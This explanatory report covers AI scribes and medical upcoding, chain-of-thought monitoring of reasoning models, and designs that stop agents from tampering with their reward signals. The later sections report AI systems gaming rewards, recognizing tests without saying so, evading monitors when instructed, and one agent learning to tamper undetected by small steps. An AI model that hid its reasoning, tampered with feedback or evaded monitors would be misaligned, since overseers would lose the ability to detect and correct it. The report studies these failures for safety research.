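Insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5, which depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. For a hospital stay, they often pay a fixed amount, which is higher if the record lists a complication. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans receive more from the government for members whose diagnosis codes indicate worse health (KFF, *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, 2026).

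Emergency doctors also use these records to learn what is wrong with a patient, and software can use them to predict who will get worse. British practices paid for meeting blood pressure targets earned more when patients looked healthier, but providers paid by diagnosis code usually earn more when patients look sicker. The more likely danger is therefore that clinicians will get so many false warnings that they miss the real ones.

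### What happened to billing

The best-controlled study is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The study compared changes in each group's billing, which removes lasting differences between physicians. Billing is measured in *relative value units*, the points Medicare uses to price doctors' work.

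Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit than they otherwise would have, and saw 0.8 more patients a week. Their weekly billing rose by 1.81 units, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 prices. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Most of the gain probably came from extra visits. The physicians averaged only about seven eligible visits a week, so billing 0.04 more units for each would add only about 0.3 units.

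Physicians chose whether to adopt the scribe and when to use it, so adopters may have differed from other physicians in ways the study did not account for. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the higher billing reflected more services, more accurate coding or *upcoding*, which means billing for more than the patient's condition justifies.

A pilot at McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, produced a much larger estimate. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, by Frost, Collier and colleagues, compared physicians' billing before and during the pilot, with no comparison group. Level 4 visits by established patients rose by 3.8% and the total number of such visits by 8.5%, for a projected gain of $2,629 per clinician per month. Managers had asked physicians to use any time saved to cut after-hours paperwork, not to see more patients.

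The San Francisco result works out to about $254 a month, a tenth of McLeod's figure. HIT Consultant reports another study in which visits rose by 1.7%, bringing in about $167 per clinician per month. *Administrative AI* (2026), by PHTI, a non-profit institute that evaluates health technology, cites a larger gain of $1,004 a month at one health system, but that figure comes from a scribe vendor's report. Hospitals deciding whether to buy a scribe should probably expect a gain nearer the lower figures.

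Scribes may also increase the number of diagnoses in each note. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a Texas cancer practice where the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count toward risk-based payments rose by 14% per visit, according to the company that supplied the scribe. The paper gives no comparison group for either figure.

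### Fuller records or better-paid ones?

These increases could mean that doctors used to leave things out. Dai and colleagues write that busy clinicians commonly omit longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. When an AI scribe records these details, the higher bill is accurate and the next doctor gets a better record.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* favours this explanation. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose between 2018 and 2024 by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients. The analysis has no comparison group, and scribes spread mainly toward the end of the period. Billing rules also changed in 2021, letting doctors choose a level based on their decision-making or time alone.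 In US physician offices generally, the share of visits billed under the level 4 code for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems would therefore probably have happened without scribes.

Hospital claims give more reason for suspicion. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points at the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, compared with four points at the other hospitals.

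They then looked at one diagnosis, anaemia caused by blood loss, in women who had given birth. Where this code grew most, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. If women had really been bleeding more, transfusions should have risen much further.

Better recording could explain part of the increase. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, which coded 7.9% of maternity admissions this way, and milder anaemia doesn't need a transfusion. But their rate kept rising after they caught up, while the other hospitals were still at 8.2% by 2025. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the most direct evidence of overcoding,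 although the insurer had a financial interest in the result and chose an extreme case.

The role of AI is much less certain. Wennberg and colleagues infer it from timing and companies' announcements, without comparing hospitals that used the tools with hospitals that did not. They also cite studies that found a similar upward drift in the 2010s, when people coded by hand. The insurers' association has since estimated that more intensive coding cost its members $942 million over two years (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, some of which a tool can derive from a single laboratory value (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026).

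Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) points to an ageing population and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals. It also says a standard measure of how sick inpatients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. These trends may explain a gradual national rise, but they can't easily explain why one diagnosis tripled in three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

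### What the notes leave out or add

Omissions are the most common measured error in AI-written notes, although insurers worry about notes that contain too much. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026), from a trade site for medical coders, describes a pilot in which 31 physicians drafted 7,545 notes with a scribe. Among 356 notes that reviewers checked, accidental omissions were the most frequent type of error, at 18%. In a second evaluation, the quality of human and AI notes differed most in thoroughness.

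An AI scribe can omit important details and still raise the bill if it records the diagnoses that bring in payment. Payment also affects which omissions people correct. HCC Buddy warns its readers that they can never code a chronic condition that is missing from the note, which gives a hospital a financial reason to look for it. The hospital has no such reason to look for a missing remark about dizziness, although the remark might matter more to the next doctor.

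Omissions are also harder to find than invented details. A doctor who reads a draft may notice an invented symptom, but he has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. A recording would provide an independent check, but GAO notes that some tools do not keep recordings or transcripts. It found few independent studies of accuracy and warned that errors could harm patients and lead to wrong payments.

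*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) comes closest to evidence about care. It compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Massachusetts hospital systems, matching patients by background and health. A language model estimated the level of psychiatric symptoms in each note, and the estimates were higher for notes written with AI scribes. Yet doctors who used AI scribes were less likely to refer the patient, record a new psychiatric diagnosis or prescribe an antidepressant, with an odds ratio of 0.83 compared with visits in the same period without a scribe. If 20% of visits without a scribe led to one of these steps, about 17% of visits with an AI scribe would. Visits with human scribes showed no clear difference.

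The study found more recorded symptoms but less recorded treatment, which is worrying. However, it did not follow what happened to the patients, and doctors chose which visits to record. The finding is also not evidence that billing was the cause, since a new diagnosis counted as a treatment step and pressure to add codes should therefore have increased recorded treatment.

None of these studies tests whether billing pressure on AI-written notes makes patients less safe. The claim that it does is still an inference from the incentives, the coding changes and the errors.

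### A borderline blood test becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a woman loses an ordinary amount of blood in childbirth. A test the next morning shows slightly low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, but she feels well and needs no treatment. The AI scribe includes the result in the note, the coding tool proposes "acute posthemorrhagic anaemia", and a busy doctor accepts it.

The code counts as a complication. If the insurer pays $9,000 for a birth without complications and $11,000 for one with them, the hospital earns $2,000 more for the same care.

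The diagnosis stays in her record. Suppose the hospital uses a risk model to choose which new mothers a nurse should phone after they go home. Engineers trained it on older records, and the anaemia code is the only sign of bleeding it uses. The table applies the rates Wennberg and colleagues found at the fast-growing hospitals to 10,000 births. It counts each woman who had a transfusion as a serious case and rests on the assumption that all of these women also have the code.

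| | Older records | After coding changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the anaemia code | 400 | 1,230 |
| Serious cases among them | 80 | 120 |
| True risk for a woman with the code | 20% | 10% |
| Risk the model assigns her | 20% | 20% |
| Serious cases reached with 400 calls | 80 | 39 |

The model now predicts 246 serious cases instead of 120. The nurses still have time for only 400 calls. Because the model gives all 1,230 women the same score, the nurses reach about a third of the serious cases, down from all of them before the change.

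Retraining the model on new records would correct its risk estimate to 10%, but the nurses would still reach only 39 serious cases because the code no longer separates serious from mild. The retrained model would also underestimate the risk at a hospital that still coded the old way, where the code meant a risk of 20%. A model that used the haemoglobin result itself would be much less affected.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone cheating. The table would be the same if every extra code recorded a real mild case that doctors used to ignore.

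Coding habits have already raised the scores produced by a large risk model that sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) found that members' average risk score in 2021 was 1.26, compared with 1.07 for a similar group in traditional Medicare, where insurers gain nothing from extra diagnoses. The study predates most use of AI scribes and concerns a payment model, so it supports the claim that coding habits can change a risk model's output but does not show that any hospital's warning system has failed.

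Medicare already adjusts payments to offset this heavier coding, and Dai and colleagues expect larger adjustments if AI captures more diagnoses. A uniform reduction takes money from plans that code accurately and still leaves plans that code heavily with part of their gain. Lowering an alarm limit has the same weakness when only some operators understate their readings.

### Lower payments, audits and separate tools

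Some insurers now reduce payments automatically. In October 2025 Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 visits one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Advisory Board (2026) puts the average difference under such programs at $50 a visit. The hospital association objects that insurers often cut payments without reading the medical record and then reverse many of the cuts on appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict automated reductions.

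These cuts may encourage what they are supposed to stop, because a doctor who needs a note that clearly supports a level 4 payment has another reason to use a tool that writes long notes. PHTI warns that clinics without scribes could lose income to cuts meant for clinics that have them, and that hospitals without AI tools are disproportionately small and rural. Insurers, hospitals and officials at its workshop generally favoured lowering the price of the affected services. They also suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped produce a code, which would let researchers test the link that Wennberg and colleagues could only infer.

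Wennberg and colleagues want payment for a severe diagnosis to depend on objective clinical signs and on treatment. Laboratory criteria would have stopped many of the anaemia codes in the audit. Requiring treatment is riskier, because a hospital could then earn more by giving a transfusion that the patient did not need.

Dai and colleagues propose that health systems turn off automatic acceptance of suggested diagnoses and audit random visits by comparing the audio with the signed note. These audits could catch both omissions and additions if the hospital keeps the recordings. In July 2026, GAO was still asking what information policymakers need and how federal agencies and insurers can oversee the tools.

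A hospital could also use one tool to write the note and another to propose codes, and give the first no billing information. The doctor would sign the note before seeing any codes, so a suggested diagnosis could not change the description of the patient. But separating the tools is not enough if the hospital chooses its scribe by how much money the notes bring in. When McLeod Health tested four scribes, its evaluators scored the notes for accuracy, readability and billing quality. A vendor competing on billing quality has a reason to tune its notes toward payment, even if its software never receives a code.

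## Language model reasoning used for monitoring and exposed to training rewards

Developers rely on the text a language model writes while working on a problem to find out whether the model is misbehaving. Training can change that text even if the model is scored only on its final answer.

### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another language model.

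A *monitor*, usually also a language model, reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The developer can then block or review the action. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that a monitor with access to the reasoning detected cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. They also found that penalizing the model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought can make that text less informative without ending the misbehaviour.

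*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. The first is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models compute each word in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down, so a long enough series of steps must pass through the text. The second is that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though this is only a tendency, and training can weaken it.

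The chain of thought becomes a shared feed when training reward depends on it. This happens directly if a grader scores the reasoning for being short, polite or logically valid. It can also happen indirectly:

- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good can change the reasoning too. Researchers call this *spillover*.
- People who rate answers may also see the reasoning, and their ratings then shape the grader.
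- Engineers may use a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks. Over several training runs, this can favour models whose reasoning raises no flags.
- Developers train new models partly on transcripts from old ones, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning.

### What researchers asked developers to protect

Korbak's co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as government and academic researchers. The group asked developers to devise tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, a property it calls *monitorability*. It also asked them to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer could return to an earlier saved version.

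They did not ask for a complete ban on training the reasoning. A developer might accept slightly less informative reasoning if scoring it made the model behave much better. They acknowledged that nobody knew how much of this training the reasoning could undergo before it stopped being informative.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what developers would need before they could use monitoring of a model's reasoning as the basis for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Leading models would have to keep reasoning in readable text, or developers would have to train a second model to translate their reasoning into readable text. Developers would also have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing any reasoning, since a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have nothing to flag.

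### Current company rules

OpenAI's rule is to reward the results of reasoning but not supervise the reasoning itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training then gives the model no direct incentive to leave misaligned ideas out of its reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable, but also to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

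The rule has become harder to apply. Pachocki notes that models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes them harder to separate from the text it wants to leave unsupervised.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states a similar rule, which also covers monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic lists two exceptions. One was an accident. In the other, filters with access to the reasoning screened some training examples taken from earlier models' transcripts. Some of Anthropic's much older models also had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Because each generation has learned partly from the previous one's transcripts, a rule adopted today can't fully remove the effects of earlier training.

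Anthropic acts on what its monitors find, which could create indirect pressure. To limit this, it keeps the material for monitoring, testing and training separate. It does not train on its monitors or audits. When they reveal a problem, engineers build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from situations unlike those in the test.

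### Reasoning graded by accident

A technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected customers in April 2026. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

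Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning. It thought the error might have affected how well the model could reason without visible text or keep information out of its reasoning. It still rated the model's overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research describes an earlier error of this kind, which exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning, so these errors do not show how carefully the company handles safety measures it depends on more.

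Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, and an inspector would need roughly 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. Redwood also proposes an automated test that works at that scale, in which engineers change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and check whether the reward changes.

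In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later disclosed that an automated search of its past training had found graders with access to several models' reasoning. For one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

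OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

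Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It still worried about rare remarks. If the reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 attempts in every million, too few to change an average score noticeably. But the training could still remove those remarks, which are the ones investigators most need to see. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that grading the reasoning had suppressed concerning content of this kind.

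None of these accounts describes a warning that was missed because the reasoning had been exposed to training rewards. They show that two companies graded the reasoning despite their rules against it, and that neither could determine the full effect afterwards.

### How informative the reasoning still is

Reasoning can become less informative even when nobody grades it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for tracking this. In some, researchers add a hint to a question and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced a model's answer. In others, they ask the monitor which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats.

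The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative cases.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, averaged across the tests, Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these cases, information that researchers had added changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave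 a justification that seemed unrelated to that information.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers mentioned the hint more often. OpenAI attributes other parts to quirks of the tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition maths problems without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes (its "time horizon"), compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is real, Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks, so monitors have less to read.

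The institute also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with more control over its reasoning text may be better able to leave things out. The institute did not test evasion directly, but in OpenAI's own tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required.

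Developers disagree with some outside observers about the cause of the decline. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper and now works on OpenAI's models, attributes it to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to direct pressure on its reasoning or changes in its architecture. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for the existing trend to explain. It also points to Astra's use of *recurrent depth*, a technique that lets a model think more without writing anything down. OpenAI says the technique has had minimal effect.

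The decline is more puzzling in light of earlier OpenAI research, which found that a small open model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Astra, however, has much more control than its predecessors. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a harmful training choice but will not willingly make a model less intelligent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core research goal. In its system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It has not published that limit, which makes the commitment harder to judge.

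### Reasons to shape the reasoning anyway

Companies have a commercial incentive to clean up reasoning that users can see, since it may contain offensive or legally risky text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that letting users read the reasoning could help them report problems. But it could also lead companies to train the reasoning to look safe, so Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show it.

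A developer can avoid that pressure by hiding the original reasoning and showing users a summary, but this reduces outside scrutiny. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Evaluators who depend on summaries may therefore have much less to check than the developer's own monitors do.

Another argument is that the reasoning text may not be worth protecting, because it does not fully reflect how a model reaches its answers. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning is complete and accurate, and it cites studies in which models left out unflattering information.

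Anthropic defends the narrower claim that if the written reasoning does not legibly include some information, the model probably gets little benefit from the written steps when it uses that information. To check for hidden meanings in the wording, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was apparently not using the exact words as a code, at least in maths.

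That makes the text useful for detecting misbehaviour that takes many steps to plan, but much less useful for preventing simple harmful actions. Korbak and colleagues also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, because a model could do the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

Developers also have a reason to reward brevity, because longer reasoning takes more computing power. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, then had another language model rate the completeness and readability of its reasoning from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

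They then gave the model further training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for one pair is

log(*P* / *P̄*)

where *P* is the probability of the output given its own reasoning, and *P̄* is the average probability of that output across all the reasoning texts for the question. Suppose there are four texts, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero, because reading that particular text tells a monitor nothing about what the model will do.

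The table shows the results after the longer of two periods of training for brevity.

| Questions | Lost rating recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Developers can therefore restore some of the lost information while keeping most of the savings. The recovery was greatest on science questions, the kind used in training, and smallest on maths questions. Performance on the mixed and maths questions stayed the same or improved.

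Anwar and colleagues also tried the method on a model whose earlier training had penalized what a monitor read. It raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead brought the share of cheating caught to 3.9%, so length alone does not explain the gain. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, which suggests that avoiding such penalties is safer than trying to reverse their effects later.

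The repair also rewards informativeness, which carries the usual risk that training will raise the score in some unwanted way. Anwar and colleagues leave monitors' verdicts out of the reward, so the model cannot learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They also penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, to discourage it from inventing a private code. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning.

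Shielding the reasoning from training could have another drawback, since it may prevent developers from correcting harmful ways of thinking. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially safer. Their advice to weigh any gain in safety against the loss of monitorability seems more sensible than an absolute ban, if developers measure both before deciding.

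### Readings of a model's internal activity

Developers can also monitor *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts such as deception or being tested. These patterns might reveal something the model never writes down.

According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, internal readings from Anthropic's behavioural tests of Mythos Preview indicated that the model had recognized a possible test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the text would have missed this, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

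Anthropic also used readings of the model's internals during training. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, describes a program that sampled transcripts and flagged those in which patterns linked to deception, cheating or distress were in the top 1%. The flagged transcripts were unusual but not necessarily bad, so the program then grouped them and filtered for concerning behaviour.

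Some tools of this kind translate internal activity into text. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reported that these tools are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move from trying to explain models completely to methods that the team can test on current models. Pachocki wants OpenAI to combine activation monitoring with reading the chain of thought.

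Activations are not fully independent of the written reasoning, because the same network produces both. A change in training could make both less informative at once, a common-cause failure. If developers rewarded a model for not triggering an activation monitor, activations would also become a feed used for both monitoring and training. Anwar and colleagues found that training for more informative reasoning also improved activation-based predictions of unsafe behaviour. This is encouraging for efforts to repair monitoring, but it is also evidence that training aimed at one feed can alter the other.

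## Ways to separate and protect a shared feed when an AI system is rewarded on it

OpenAI and Anthropic try to protect their models' reasoning by not using it to calculate reward. Engineers can protect a shared feed in other ways, and the right choice depends on how the AI can affect the feed's readings and how those readings affect its reward.

### Testing for a conflict

A *causal influence diagram* uses arrows to show how an agent's decision affects the world and, through it, the agent's reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that the agent in such a diagram can have an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its reward.

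Suppose an AI runs a heated tank in a chemical plant, where more heat makes more product. A thermometer in the tank sounds an alarm above 150 °C. The AI earns points for product and loses points whenever the reading exceeds 140 °C. It can also start a rinse that cleans the thermometer with cold water. The reading then lies on two paths:

- heat → tank temperature → reading → reward
- rinse → temperature of the thermometer itself → reading → reward

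The AI can improve its score by keeping the tank cool, as the engineers intended (the upper path), or by rinsing the thermometer whenever the tank gets hot (the lower path). Rinsing it also keeps the alarm silent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this *RF-input tampering*, because the agent corrupts the input to its reward function. Any useful temperature controller has an incentive to control the reading, so the engineers should apply the test to everything that can change the reading, including the thermometer's condition.

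The diagram can also show less obvious conflicts. Suppose the engineers drop the penalty for high readings, but the alarm shuts the plant down. A shutdown reduces output, so the AI still gains by rinsing the thermometer, even though its reward formula no longer includes temperature.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and that engineers must know the causal links before they can use it. If nobody realises that a pump's vibration disturbs the thermometer, the diagram will make the design look safer than it is. The test also ignores side effects, so an AI with no incentive to spoil a reading may still do so by accident.

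### A separate sensor and a one-way link

The plant could fit a second thermometer that serves only the alarm, much as Criterion 24 limits sharing in nuclear plants. If the rinse cannot reach it, the AI can still cheat on its reward by manipulating the original thermometer, but doing so no longer disables the alarm. The plant has to pay for the second thermometer's upkeep, and a common-cause failure could still disable both thermometers.

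A cheaper option is to consult an expensive sensor only when there is reason to doubt the ordinary one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) works out when this is worthwhile for a controller whose sensor data an attacker may have falsified. If false alarms and missed attacks are weighted equally, consulting the expensive sensor is worthwhile only when suspicion is moderate, and it is never worthwhile if the sensor costs too much to use.

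For example, suppose the ordinary sensor detects 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm 30% of the time, while the expensive one detects 95% and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the chance of an attack is 50%, the expensive sensor cuts the chance of a wrong conclusion from 30% to 5%. If the chance of an attack is only 2%, it brings no benefit. Even when the expensive sensor signals an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only 28%, so the controller's best guess is still that there is no attack.

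In a dangerous plant, a missed attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm, which justifies checking at lower suspicion. An AI that learned what triggers a check could avoid checks by never looking suspicious, so the plant should make some checks at random.

A one-way link lets data flow from the sensor to the AI but carries nothing back, so the AI cannot overwrite a stored reading or change an alarm limit. It does not prevent the rinse, just as it would not have stopped anyone from sprinkling Delhi's air monitors with water, which requires no access to the data network. An AI with only a one-way link can advise but cannot control anything. A controller needs a separate channel for commands, and engineers can set that channel to accept heat changes but block rinse commands.

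Removing an action that lets an agent game its reward can make the agent much more likely to learn the intended task. In a small simulation in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), only 4 of 20 training runs solved the task when the agent had a free reset action it could exploit this way, while all 20 did without it.

### Keeping the reading out of the reward

A company could forbid its engineers from using alarm readings in any reward. This would resemble the state bans on using aircraft broadcasts for billing, or the FAA's promise not to use flight data to punish pilots. A ban needs no new equipment, but the engineers give up a useful training signal.

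Developers may also break the rule by accident, as Anthropic did with its models' reasoning. They could catch this with Redwood Research's test, adapted to change the alarm reading instead of the reasoning. But the test would miss indirect pressure, such as keeping whichever of ten trained versions sets off the fewest alarms.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) recommends removing an agent's incentive to control anything "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. Removing the incentive is safe only if the thing is also stable, meaning that an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to harm it by accident. The thermometer's condition is probably stable, because an AI with no reason to rinse the thermometer would seldom do so. The tank's temperature is not stable, because an AI that earned points only for product would overheat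 the tank. The plant would therefore need a separate device to cap the heat.

Everitt and colleagues describe a way to keep the useful incentive while removing the harmful one. A program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks has an incentive to manipulate users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original preferences. Similarly, the plant could base the penalty on the temperature that a model predicts from the heat supplied. Rinsing the thermometer would not change that prediction. But if a cooling pipe clogged, the prediction would stay low while the tank overheated. The AI might also learn to favour settings at which the model predicts too low a temperature.

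### Feedback on actions the AI did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) considered an agent that can tamper with its feedback channel. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, so training reinforces an action that corrupts its own feedback. In *decoupled approval*, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy, the rule by which it chooses. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only that rating changes the policy.

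Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the system records at that moment. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Feedback method | Average recorded rating of working | Average recorded rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
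| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only its own rating | 1 | 5 |

With decoupled approval, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever tampering adds an equal amount to every rating. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings, as in the last row. In that row, working would still stay ahead if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time, because the average bonus would be below 1, so the method is safer for an agent that has not yet learned to tamper.

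The method was tested in a simulated world where an agent collected apples. The world stored feedback to the agent as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
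| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback stored where the agent cannot reach it | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. An agent trained on approval optimizes only for the rating of its next action, so it gains nothing by seeking out chances to tamper. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that could not reach its feedback. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

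The detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent penalized for detected tampering during training learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This is good evidence against putting a safety monitor into the reward.

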